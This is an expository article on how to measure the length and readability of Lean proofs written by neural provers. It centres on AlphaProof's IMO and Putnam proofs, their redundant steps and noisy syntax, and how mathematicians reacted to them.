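# Length and readability of Lean proofs found by AlphaProof and other neural provers

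## Lean proofs and the ways to measure them

Neural provers are machine-learning systems that write mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer program can check every step. The best known is AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind. In 2024 it solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly competition for the world's strongest school mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that first appeared in 2013. The proofs are correct, but many Lean users who read them found them ugly, and later provers have drawn complaints about very long proofs. Whether those complaints are fair depends on what Lean checks, what it leaves to the writer, and how one measures the length of a proof.

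### What Lean checks

A Lean proof begins with a statement in formal syntax, which is the first goal. The writer works on it with tactics, which are commands that either close a goal or replace it with new ones. For example, a tactic can split the goal "P and Q" into one goal for P and another for Q. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, which encodes the whole argument down to axioms and earlier theorems. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks the term and accepts or rejects it. Lean does not pass the tactics to the kernel, as Aryal (2026) points out in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. A badly written tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Style also has no effect on whether a proof is accepted. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another".

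Most of Lean users' preferences about how proofs should be written come from Mathlib, the large community library of Lean mathematics. It holds about 250,000 theorems, definitions and other declarations. Contributors review each other's proofs before accepting them, and they often shorten or rewrite a proof to fit the library's conventions. When Lean users call a proof idiomatic, they usually mean that it looks like Mathlib.

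Nobody wants to write out every logical step by hand. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook, describes the challenge of the field as getting the computer to fill in as many details as possible. A few automated tactics do much of that work:

- `simp` rewrites a goal with a stock of library facts until nothing simplifies further.
- `norm_num` evaluates expressions with concrete numbers, such as 2 + 3 < 7.
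- `omega` settles linear equations and inequalities between whole numbers.
- `linarith` looks for a linear combination of known inequalities that proves the goal.
- `nlinarith` does the same after multiplying some of the inequalities together, so it can also handle squares and products. The writer can give it extra facts as hints.

### One theorem, three proofs

Aryal illustrates the system with a small theorem about natural numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1.

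```lean
theorem small_chain (a b c : Nat) (ab : a ≤ b) (bc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have ac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans ab bc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le ac
```

Everything before `by` is the statement, with names for its two hypotheses. The tactic `have` then proves an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, using the library lemma `Nat.le_trans` (≤ is transitive), and names it `ac`. The last line finishes the proof with the lemma that a number at most c is also at most c + 1.

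Lean also accepts this proof of the same statement:

```lean
  omega
```

And it accepts a version that uses the same two lemmas as the first but never names the claim in the middle:

```lean
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans ab bc)
```

The first version makes it easiest to see why the theorem holds. The nested version takes a little more effort to understand, and the `omega` proof doesn't show the reason at all.

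### Measures of length

Counting lines is the easiest way to measure a proof's length, but also the easiest to distort, because a writer can spread the same proof over one line or ten. Counting characters avoids that problem but penalises long lemma names. Both counts also depend on whether comments are included. Human Lean experts wrote the comments in AlphaProof's published IMO proofs, as team member Wieser (2024) explained on the Lean community's chat forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, so a fair count of the machine's output has to leave them out.

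Researchers often measure a proof's length in tokens, where a token is a name, a number or a symbol. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains a language model to shorten proofs, ignores comments and line breaks when it counts tokens, and counts a long name the same as a short one. *ImProver 2* (2026), which also shortens proofs, counts tactics instead. This is closer to the number of steps in the argument, but it gives a trivial step the same weight as an `nlinarith` call with half a dozen hints.

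One can also count only the tactics on the longest branch, meaning the longest path from the start of the proof to a closed goal. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" might introduce the hypothesis, split the goal in two, and close each half with one tactic. It has four tactics, but its longest branch has three. The gap grows with the proof. A proof that splits into four goals needing ten tactics each has 41 tactics and a longest branch of 11, so by this measure it is shorter than an unbranched proof of 20. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on AlphaProof, explains that the reward in the system's training depends on the length of the longest branch.

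Finally, one can measure the proof term instead of the text. Aryal counts the nodes of the term, viewed as a tree. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), which presents a tool that searches for terms directly, counts the symbols in the term, excluding the types attached to its named parts.

Here are the three small proofs under all of these measures. The counts cover only what follows `by` and exclude indentation. The token counts use the rules of the counter printed in *Lean Refactor* (2026), and the last row uses the symbol count from the Canonical paper.

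| Measure | Named claim | Nested | `omega` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Characters | 63 | 44 | 5 |
| Tokens | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Tactics | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest branch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Symbols in the proof term | 10 | 9 | many more |

The `omega` proof is the shortest by far in tokens, ties with the nested proof in tactics, and has the longest proof term. Its term is long because `omega` has to give the kernel a proof it can check. It assumes the opposite of the goal, derives a contradiction by combining inequalities, and writes that derivation into the term as a certificate, which can be huge. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* compares Canonical with two general-purpose automated tactics and reports that, on problems both tools solved, its terms are on average 18 times shorter than Aesop's and 251 times shorter than Duper's.

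Different texts can also produce the same term. A university course, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, proves modus ponens once with tactics and once by writing the term directly, and Lean produces the same term both times. So much of what a reader sees doesn't affect term size, and text length leaves out much of what the kernel checks. McAllester (1993) raised a version of this problem in *Expansion Factors*. He argued that if special-purpose tactics can hide parts of a proof, an honest count should include everything that somebody had to add to the system to prove the theorem. I know of no simple way to apply that rule to a general tool like `omega`, and McAllester relied on best judgement.

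Named claims are the clearest example of how a longer proof can be easier to read. Suppose a proof uses an intermediate claim u times, and the claim's own proof has size p. Without the name, the term needs u copies of that proof. With the name, it needs one copy, plus u references and one extra node for the naming. This gives Aryal's rule that the name saves space only when (u − 1) · p > u + 1. Naming a claim that is used once, like `ac`, never saves space, yet 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used exactly once. Human authors evidently accept some extra length to make a proof easier to follow. They also enjoy golfing, or rewriting a proof to be as short as possible. *ImProver 2* defends golfing by arguing that shorter proofs are often easier to read and maintain, but cautions that its metrics are proxies that no human reviewers have validated.

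A raw count also needs a baseline. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that the median proof has 10 to 17 tokens in three human-written libraries, including Mathlib, so the 13-token proof above is of ordinary length. In four AI-written libraries, the median is 22 to 49. But Mathlib is a polished library of general results, while a competition solution is a one-off proof. *Lean Census* also examines one-off proofs that the Mathlib community keeps outside the main library, and counts 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 in Mathlib and 0.81 to 3.22 in the AI-written libraries. Some of the difference between machine proofs and Mathlib proofs may therefore come from their different purposes.

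### The de Bruijn factor

The other natural comparison is with the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose. N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof-checking language Automath, noticed that formal translations of a careful text were longer than the original by a roughly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk defines this factor as the size of the formal text divided by the size of the informal text in the typesetting language TeX. He compresses both files first so that long names and white space have little effect. For an Automath translation of a textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, the ratio was 3.9 before compression and 3.7 after.

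De Bruijn factors near four are common, though Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* also lists one formalisation at 0.44 and another at 8.8. He suspects that people pick texts whose difficulty suits their system. In the forum thread *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, started by the mathematician Buzzard (2020), Bryan Gin-ge Chen calculated a factor of 5.12 for a Lean proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a result about Boolean functions. The factor fell to 3.42 after he removed the comments from the Lean file.

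Wiedijk thinks one can measure the factor objectively only when somebody has translated an existing text, but a neural prover that finds its own argument has no source text. One can still compare its proof with a human solution to the same problem, but the ratio then reflects both the extra length that formal language adds and the difference between the two arguments.

### Four complaints

People who dislike a machine-written proof may be objecting to its length, readability, idiom or mathematics. These problems often occur together, and readers tend to describe them all with one word, such as "ugly", but each can occur alone.

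Length is the easiest to test, once the critic has named a measure and a comparison. Readability is much harder to test because it depends on the reader as well as the text. A short proof can be very hard to read if it relies on a dense step, a single tactic call that completes much of the argument. The one-word `omega` proof causes no difficulty because anyone can see why the theorem is true. But when a single call to `nlinarith` proves a difficult inequality, the reader may have no idea why it works.

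A proof is unidiomatic when experienced users would have written it differently, for example because it has odd syntax, needless brackets, strange names, or a roundabout lemma where a standard one exists. This can be measured roughly. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source and tested how well it predicted other Lean code. The model averaged 7.00 bits per token on a large AI-written library from OpenAI and 5.15 on Mathlib text it had not seen, where higher means less predictable. But it averaged 6.67 on human research projects, and names accounted for 76% of the gap between OpenAI's library and Mathlib. Idiom also changes over time. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with a newer tactic, `lia`, that does the same job, so a proof can become old-fashioned without being edited.

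Mathematical strangeness concerns the argument itself. Lean would accept this proof of the small theorem:

```lean
  by_cases h : a = 7 <;> omega
```

The proof splits into two cases, a = 7 and a ≠ 7, and handles both in the same way. It fits on one line and its syntax is normal, but no mathematician would write it. The case split is redundant because the proof works without it. Mathlib has an automatic check for useless tactics, but according to *LeanPolish* (2026) it flags only those whose removal leaves the proof state unchanged. The case split changes the state by turning one goal into two, so the check would not flag it.

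The remedies for length and poor readability also differ. In Wieser's forum thread, Jason Gross argued that a system can learn to aim for the shortest proof, or the one that takes the least computation to check, without human examples, but has to learn an idiomatic and understandable style from human proofs.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof is a step-by-step prover. A neural network takes the current goal and suggests tactics, Lean runs them, and a search program explores the resulting goals until it has a complete proof or runs out of budget. The network first learned Lean's tactics from about 300,000 examples taken from human proofs in Mathlib. It then trained on the proofs and disproofs it found for formal problems from a pool of about 80 million.

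For the 2024 IMO, human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted nearly all the wrong ones for Problems 1 and 2, but only 7% of the wrong ones for Problem 6. It then proved Problems 1 and 6 (algebra) and Problem 2 (number theory), but did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took two to three days of computation for each problem it solved, during which it generated variants of the problem and trained on them.

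A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem without using Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that the two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the competition. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both mathematicians with IMO gold medals, judged the solutions under the official rules and gave all three Lean proofs full marks. Kevin Lacker remarked in the forum thread that those rules award no extra points for a shorter proof.

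## What the published AlphaProof proofs look like

Google DeepMind has published AlphaProof's proofs in two batches. In July 2024 it released the three IMO proofs, with comments in English. The supplement to the main AlphaProof paper, published in November 2025, contains six more: one for an older IMO problem and five for problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The paper also reprints code from 2024. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, says this code is effectively the same as in the first release, except that the team removed the comments to make it fit on a page. Since people wrote those comments, the version without them is closer to what the machine produced. One of the commenters, posting as llllvvuu, explained in Wieser's 2024 thread that without comments the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand".

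The six proofs in the supplement are a small selection of those AlphaProof found. At its largest computing budget, it solved 72.6% of the algebra problems and 75.7% of the number theory problems in Hubert and colleagues' IMO benchmark. The captions give each proof's topic but not the reason it was chosen, so the six may be tidier or messier than AlphaProof's usual proofs.

### A proof in two tactics

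The shortest of the six solves Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO. The problem gives four positive real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. In shortened form, they are:

```lean
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted …
nlinarith [this …, pow_three (a-b), …]
```

The first tactic uses the weighted AM–GM inequality, which says that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Here a, b, c and d serve both as the numbers and as the weights, so the lemma gives

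aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It is now enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1. Take a = 0.4, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1. The first bracket is 2.0 and the second is 0.30, so the product is 0.60, safely below 1. (The original expression is about 0.56, so AM–GM loses little here.)

The second tactic has to prove this for all permitted values, but it gives the reader almost no help in seeing why it is true. The hint `pow_three (a-b)` only states that (a − b)³ equals (a − b)(a − b)(a − b), which is true of any number. Three more hints, left out above, do the same for b − c, c − d and 1 − a. The hints probably work because `nlinarith` searches them for squares and adds the fact that each square is at least zero. Writing out the cube exposes the square (a − b)². But the proof text doesn't show how the squares combine to prove the inequality.

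A person could finish the proof like this. Since the four numbers add up to 1, so does the cube of their sum. Expanding the cube gives

a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d) + b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d) + c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d) + d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d)

plus 6(abc + abd + acd + bcd). Because a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, each of the four brackets is at least a + 2b + 3c + 4d. So the product we want to bound is no larger than the displayed sum, which is less than 1 because the leftover terms are positive. With the sample numbers, the product is 0.60, the displayed sum is 0.70, and the leftover terms make up the remaining 0.30.

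AlphaProof's version of the proof is about 270 characters long and starts with a step that is standard for human solvers. It lacks only an explanation of the second half.

### The size of the longer proofs

The Putnam proofs are much longer. The table counts only outermost tactics, not those inside another tactic's arguments. The character counts are approximate and exclude the statement.

| Problem | Topic | Outermost tactics | Characters |
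|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2020 P2 | Inequality | 2 | 270 |
| Putnam 2018 B5 | Partial derivatives | 21 | 1,450 |
| Putnam 2000 A1 | Infinite sums | 16 | 1,700 |
| Putnam 1996 A2 | Plane geometry | 20 | 1,900 |
| Putnam 2002 A2 | Points on a sphere | 26 | 2,450 |
| Putnam 2016 A3 | Integral | 31 | 3,250 |

The supplement breaks long lines to fit the page, so a line count would be a poor measure of proof length. Wieser says the team released the Putnam proofs only as a PDF because the benchmark's maintainer had worried about leakage.

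The tactic counts also depend on the counting rule. The 2020 proof has two outermost tactics, but the first contains five calls to `linarith`, each proving that some number is non-negative. The 2000 A1 proof has 16 outermost tactics and another 16 `by` blocks inside them. Its longest branch has only eight tactics because the proof splits into several goals. In the 2018 B5 proof, the longest branch has 14 of the 21 tactics.

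Only one length has been made public for the 2024 proofs. In a later forum thread, Meiburg's *Harmonic* (2025), Justin Asher put AlphaProof's proof of Problem 1 at 6,400 characters. He didn't say whether he had removed the comments before counting, so the text AlphaProof generated may be shorter.

### Familiar arguments

Despite their Lean syntax, the Putnam proofs use arguments that a mathematician would recognise. Putnam 2002 A2 is to prove that, given any five points on a sphere, some closed hemisphere contains at least four of them. The usual solution is to draw a great circle through two of the points. Those two points belong to both closed hemispheres, and at least two of the other three must lie in the same hemisphere, which therefore contains at least four.

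AlphaProof does the same thing with coordinates. It puts two of the points into the first two rows of a 3 × 3 matrix and fills the last row with zeros. The row of zeros makes the determinant zero, so some non-zero vector is perpendicular to both points, and therefore to the plane of the great circle through them. The proof then checks which side of the plane each of the other three points lies on.

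Putnam 2016 A3 concerns a function f with f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x for every x ≠ 0, and asks for the integral of f from 0 to 1. Replacing x by 1 − 1/x three times brings you back to x. This gives three equations in three unknown values of f, and solving them gives

f(x) = ½ [arctan x − arctan(1 − 1/x) + arctan(1/(1 − x))].

AlphaProof's second tactic replaces the integral of f with the integral of this formula, but writes 1/(1 − x) as 1 − 1/(1 − 1/x). A reader who knows the trick can spot it immediately. Most of the other 30 tactics evaluate the new integral and prove that the functions involved are integrable. The first and last terms in the brackets together contribute π/2, and the middle one contributes π/4, so half the total is 3π/8.

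AlphaProof's argument for Putnam 2000 A1 is also standard. The problem is to find the possible values of Σxⱼ² when the xⱼ are positive and add up to a fixed number A > 0. The answer is every number strictly between 0 and A². The usual way to show that all of these values occur is to use the geometric series xⱼ = A(1 − r)rʲ, with r between 0 and 1. Its terms add up to A, and their squares add up to A²(1 − r)/(1 + r), which falls continuously from A² towards 0 as r grows from 0 to 1. AlphaProof also uses a geometric series and finishes with the intermediate value theorem.

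So the mathematics in these three proofs isn't alien. What makes them hard to read is mostly how AlphaProof writes them down.

### Surface noise

Some of the clutter has no effect on the argument at all. The best-known example comes from Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which is about functions on the rational numbers. Where a person would write `u (-a)`, meaning the function u applied to −a, AlphaProof wrote

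```lean
(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))
```

Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert who picked out this example in Wieser's 2024 thread, explained why the extra symbols do nothing. The arrow `↑` converts a value to another type, but `a` is already a rational number. The symbol `@` exposes hidden arguments, and there are none here. The operator `<|` applies the function on its left to whatever is on its right, but the brackets that follow already do this, and two of those three pairs are also unnecessary.

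The supplement is full of similar noise. In the 2000 A1 proof, AlphaProof writes the tactic `fun_prop` as `(by(((fun_prop))))`. In the 2018 B5 proof, it sometimes writes the number 1 as `01`. Four of the six proofs have a variable named `and`, which is already the name of a logical operation in Lean. In the proof of 1996 A2, a geometry problem, `and` is a point in the plane, so `2 • and-b` means `b` subtracted from twice that point.

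Some of the syntax surprised even expert users. Jireh Loreaux hadn't known that `(x:)` was valid Lean. Van Doorn asked what a full stop meant among a function's inputs, and Wieser replied that he had recently asked the forum the same question. In the *Harmonic* thread, Joseph Myers added that some of the 2024 proofs still contained `hint`, a tactic that tries several others and suggests one that works. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with the suggestion.

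This kind of noise is fairly easy to remove. When Martin Dvořák asked for the original proofs with normal formatting, Wieser suggested running the published code through Lean's pretty-printer. That would fix the spacing and line breaks, but it wouldn't rename `and` or remove the extra brackets, since both are part of the code's structure. Another simple program could do much of that without analyzing the proof's reasoning.

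### Steps that do nothing

A redundant step is different because it is part of the argument that Lean checks. The best-known example is at the start of AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2024 IMO. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) such that gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) has the same value for every sufficiently large n, and the only such pair is (1, 1).

According to van Doorn, AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`, before it introduces any variables. Induction normally proves a statement for every natural number n by proving it for n = 0 and then showing that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. But the statement of Problem 2 doesn't involve 12, so the base case is the whole problem and the induction step proves only that the theorem implies itself.

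The same trick applied to the small theorem in the previous section would look like this:

```lean
  induction (10)+2 with
  | zero => omega
  | succ n ih => exact ih
```

The second line proves the theorem. The third line closes the goal with `ih`, which already states the theorem. You could delete the first and third lines and keep `omega`.

AlphaProof also did all the substantive reasoning in the base case. It closed the trivial inductive step with `congr 26`, where a person would have used `assumption`, the tactic that looks for the goal among the known facts. `congr` proves two expressions equal by matching up their parts, here down to 26 levels. It also tries the known facts along the way, which is presumably why it worked.

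The 2016 A3 proof has an even stranger pair of lines:

```lean
rcases ↑(isEmpty_or_nonempty ℝ)
· subsingleton
```

The first line splits the proof into two cases, one where there are no real numbers and one where there is at least one. The second line proves the empty case, in which any two real numbers would be equal, so the required equation would hold. The proof then continues with the other case. Deleting both lines would remove only the fact that a real number exists, which Lean's library already provides. The opening tactic, `inhabit Real`, supplies essentially the same fact and looks just as useless.

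The 2002 A2 proof also seems to include an unnecessary step. It proves that a matrix of zeros has determinant zero, but no later step refers to this fact by name. A few later tactics receive every available fact through the symbol `*`, so one would have to delete the step and run Lean again to be certain it is unnecessary. However, the determinant of a zero matrix seems unlikely to help with the inequalities those tactics prove. The same proof, along with 2000 A1 and 2016 A3, also passes the bare values `true` or `false` as hints to simplification tactics, which can't use them because neither value is a fact.

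Some steps that look pointless are necessary. In the 2016 proof, AlphaProof brings in the facts that 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. It needs them to rewrite the limits of an integral before substituting 1 − x for x, because the library lemma is stated with the limits in that form. In the 2000 proof, it shows that an infinite sum is positive by comparing the sum with term 10. Most people would use term 0, but the comparison does need some term.

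The sphere proof has a borderline case, where AlphaProof puts a minus sign in front of the second point in its matrix. The sign is mathematically unnecessary, because a vector perpendicular to a point is also perpendicular to its negative. But later steps cancel the sign, so if you deleted it, you would have to change those steps too.

We can't tell from the finished text why AlphaProof included any of this. An unnecessary induction may have helped the search, or it may just have done no harm.

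### Reasons that come after conclusions

Several of the proofs also present their arguments in an awkward order. The Lean tactic `suffices` lets a proof use a claim to finish the current goal and prove the claim afterwards, as mathematicians do when they write "it is enough to show that". Loreaux noticed that the 2024 proofs often used `suffices`. Among the six proofs in the supplement, only 2018 B5 uses it, four times.

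The problem concerns a function f from the plane to itself whose partial derivatives satisfy certain inequalities, and it asks for a proof that f never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof supposes that f takes the same value at two different points and moves along the straight line between them. The argument then appears in this order:

1. It is enough to show that a certain derivative along the line is positive.
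2. Given that, it is enough to show that a related quantity increases along the line, because f would then have different values at the two ends.
3. The quantity does increase, provided that f is differentiable along the line.
4. It is differentiable there.
5. The derivative is positive, provided that the difference between the two points is the sum of its horizontal and vertical parts.
6. It is the sum of those parts.

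So the last line of the proof establishes its most elementary fact. Each `suffices` is easy to follow alone, but a series of them makes the reader keep track of several claims that have yet to be proved. In the 2024 thread, Kevin Lacker guessed that AlphaProof leaves its tactics in the order it found them, whereas a person might rearrange them. But Kevin Buzzard remarked that the 2024 code often argues forwards, as the two-tactic inequality proof does.

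AlphaProof also gets the same effect from case splits. A person would normally prove that a function is integrable before using that fact. The 2016 proof instead splits into two cases, one where the function is integrable and one where it isn't. It finishes the main argument in the first case, then closes the second by showing that the function is integrable after all. It does this for three functions.

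The 1996 A2 proof does the same with the claim that a circle is connected (in one piece). It splits into a case where the circle is connected and a case where it isn't, and the second case cites the library theorem that a circle is connected. The proof needs these facts, but the splits are a roundabout way to establish them and separate each fact from its justification.

One case split in the 2000 A1 proof only makes sense in Lean. To show that Σxⱼ² is less than A², AlphaProof separately handles the case where the series of squares diverges. This case is impossible because the xⱼ are positive and have a finite sum, and AlphaProof has already proved elsewhere that the squares converge. But Lean's library defines the sum of a divergent series to be 0, so the case only requires 0 < A², which AlphaProof proves in one tactic. The step is valid, but a mathematician writing on paper would have no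 reason to include it.

### Dense steps and hidden names

The 2018 B5 proof also has a dense step, and this one is easier to decode than the inequality in the 2020 proof. Call the horizontal and vertical distances between the two points u and v. The proof has to show that

pu² + (q + r)uv + sv² > 0,

where p, q, r and s are partial derivatives of f. The problem says that s is positive and that ps is greater than (q + r)²/4. AlphaProof deals with u = 0 separately, and then proves the rest with a single call to `nlinarith`. One hint contains the square of 2sv + (q + r)u, and another says that u² is positive.

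Those hints are the school method of completing the square. Multiply the expression by 4s, which doesn't change its sign, and it becomes

(2sv + (q + r)u)² + (4ps − (q + r)²)u².

The first part can't be negative, and the second part is positive, so a patient reader can recover the argument from the hints. But AlphaProof writes s as `m (Pi.single 1 1) (1)`, and the others look similar, so recognizing the familiar calculation takes some work.

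The 2000 A1 proof is also hard to read because it uses names that its text never introduces. Its second tactic is `aesop`, a general-purpose tool that breaks a goal into smaller ones and names the resulting objects and facts. Later steps refer to `w`, which is the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and `left`, which is the fact that all its terms are positive. To learn what these names mean, a reader has to run the proof in Lean or work out what `aesop` must have done.

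Other proofs refer to facts by their shape. In the 1996 A2 proof, `‹_ ≤_›` means "whichever known fact has the form 'one thing is at most another'". This is concise, but a reader who can't see Lean's current list of facts may not know which fact is meant.

AlphaProof can also repeat a long expression instead of naming it. The 2002 A2 proof finds which side of the plane a point lies on by multiplying the point's three coordinates by those of the perpendicular vector and adding the results. It writes out this sum ten times, five of them for the same point, which takes up about a third of the proof. Naming the sum would have made the proof shorter and clearer.

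### Joseph Myers's versions of the 2024 problems

Mathlib's archive of competition problems contains Joseph Myers's Lean proofs of all three problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024. Wieser believes Myers wrote them without looking at AlphaProof's solutions. Myers says he followed the official solutions, but for Problem 2 he used a simpler argument from Ben Green's marking scheme. The Compfiles catalogue of formalised competition problems lists Myers's proof of Problem 2 as *Imo2024P2* and gives Mathlib's archive as the source.

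The argument works modulo ab + 1, where ab ≡ −1 and so b ≡ −1/a. Euler's theorem lets us choose a large n for which aⁿ ≡ 1/a and bⁿ ≡ 1/b. Then ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it divides their greatest common divisor. If that divisor is the same for all large n, ab + 1 must divide both expressions for every large n. We can also choose a large n for which aⁿ ≡ 1. Then ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is only possible if a = 1. Swapping a and b gives b = 1.

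For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 = 7. When n = 5, the two expressions are 35 and 245, and both are multiples of 7. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is. The greatest common divisor drops from 35 to 1, so this pair is not a solution.

The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2*, which documents Myers's proof, opens with a one-sentence English summary of this argument. Myers defines the property the problem describes, then names the common divisor and the two special exponents. More than a dozen named lemmas follow, including `a_coprime_ab_add_one` (a and ab + 1 have no common factor) and `N_le_large_n` (the first special exponent is large enough). You can follow the plan from the names and statements without reading the proofs. In AlphaProof's version, van Doorn had to get past an induction on 12 before reaching anything related to the problem.

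Some of this difference comes from the format of the task. According to the *IMO Lean formalization conventions* on Reservoir, Lean's package index, AlphaProof received each 2024 problem as a single theorem. People converted any definitions specific to a problem into hypotheses of that theorem. So AlphaProof had one proof to fill in, while Myers could divide his work into any number of definitions and lemmas. AlphaProof could still have stated and sensibly named intermediate claims inside its proof, but it had no place for separate lemmas like his.

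The human versions have also been edited more. In the *Harmonic* thread, Myers said that reviewers had golfed his archive proofs and that he had moved generally useful lemmas into Mathlib. An AI system that needs a missing lemma has to prove it inside its solution. A comparison of lengths would therefore favour the human versions, even if both proofs used the same argument. A comparison of style also favours them, since Myers was writing for Mathlib from the start. As Aryal points out, Mathlib has a house style, and a proof can depart from it without being any worse.

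The single-theorem format doesn't explain the induction on 12 or the `@@↑` in front of −a, and a reviewer would have cut both.

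## How Lean users and mathematicians judged the proofs

Google DeepMind announced its IMO result on 25 July 2024, and within the hour Lean users were examining the proofs in Wieser's forum thread. Some were impressed, some were appalled, and a few had both reactions.

### The first afternoon

Jireh Loreaux was one of the first to comment on the code. He was impressed by how complex some of the tactic calls were, such as `nlinarith` with hints that needed short proofs of their own.

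Floris van Doorn congratulated the team. Twenty minutes later, after reading the opening lines of the proofs, he called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". He objected to the layout and odd syntax, to single steps he couldn't decipher, and to "nonsense mathematical steps" such as the induction on 12, but he didn't complain about length. He was also amazed that a system taking such steps could still reach a solution.

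Kevin Lacker took the oddities less seriously. He called the induction "not even wrong, it's just weird", and said the proof was completely valid but aesthetically displeasing because it used complicated steps where simple ones would do. He and van Doorn thought a human contestant would probably get full marks for it. Van Doorn reasoned that IMO markers forgive a lot of irrelevant material if the right argument is there too. But Lacker added that a practical tool for mathematicians might need to aim for more than correctness.

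Kim Morrison thought the "insane syntax" showed that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. Morrison found this exciting but also "a little worrying", because future AI systems and human mathematicians might not be able to understand each other. Morrison also described a use for proofs that nobody understands. Mathematicians working on a large problem often want to know whether a smaller statement is true before they build on it, and a reliable "yes" would help even if they could never follow the proof.

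Two days later, Joseph Myers suggested that the pointless steps might be worth studying rather than laughing at, because they might reveal something about how the system works. In August, David Renshaw published a video explaining AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2. For the video, he rewrote the proof into what he called a "heavily cleaned-up version".

### Gowers and the missing creativity

Timothy Gowers marked the solutions with Myers, and his public remarks were about the mathematics. In Google DeepMind's announcement, he said it was very impressive that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this". Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* reported that he had expected the "magic keys" that unlock hard problems to be a bit beyond AlphaProof, and was surprised that it had found them once or twice. In the comments quoted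 in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), he discussed the system's speed and possible uses, not the style of its proofs.

Gowers was probably thinking of Problem 6 when he praised the construction. That problem is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

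f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2. A proof has to show that there are never more than two values and also give a function that produces two. Such a function isn't easy to think of, though it is easy to check. One example is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. It gives f(r) + f(−r) = 0 when r is a whole number and −2 when it isn't.

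Before the 2025 IMO, the newsletter Lemmata gave the other half a much less favorable assessment. Human solvers usually start by proving several general facts about f, then build on them. For instance, they can show that f never takes the same value twice. Putting y = x turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). If f(a) and f(b) both equal k, then f(a + k) = a + k and f(b + k) = b + k. With x = a and y = b, either equation in the original condition gives a + k = b + k, so a = b.

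According to the newsletter Lemmata, AlphaProof's solution seems to prove nothing general about f. It applies the two equations repeatedly and works through the many resulting cases, so a reader learns little about why the theorem is true. Lemmata called this approach "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take" and said that cleaning up the code wouldn't help, because no mathematician would want to engage with the underlying argument.

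Lemmata was more favorable about Problem 2. It called the code "quite ugly by human standards", but said the argument more or less matched the nicest of the official solutions. The only conceptual oddity it reported was that AlphaProof worked out what would follow from ab + 1 dividing the common divisor before proving that it does. The newsletter also tested how hard the key idea was to find. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general language model, failed to solve the problem in about a dozen attempts, but produced a valid proof in ordinary prose after it was told to work modulo ab + 1 and use Euler's theorem. Lemmata concluded that the problem didn't require too much insight, and that the two problems AlphaProof failed to solve needed more creativity.

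Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) agreed on both problems. It called the solution to Problem 2 "reasonably human-like" and the one to Problem 6 a long and tedious case analysis. It added that none of the seven solutions to Problem 6 in the organisers' guide for markers looks like AlphaProof's. But the two articles should probably count as one opinion, because they share much of their argument and wording, including the phrase "grind it out".

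Gowers and Lemmata can both be right, since AlphaProof may have found a clever function for one half of Problem 6 and proved the other half through laborious, routine steps. The low-road criticism doesn't apply to all of AlphaProof's published proofs, because several of its Putnam proofs use the standard human argument.

### Macbeth's case for fewer, clearer steps

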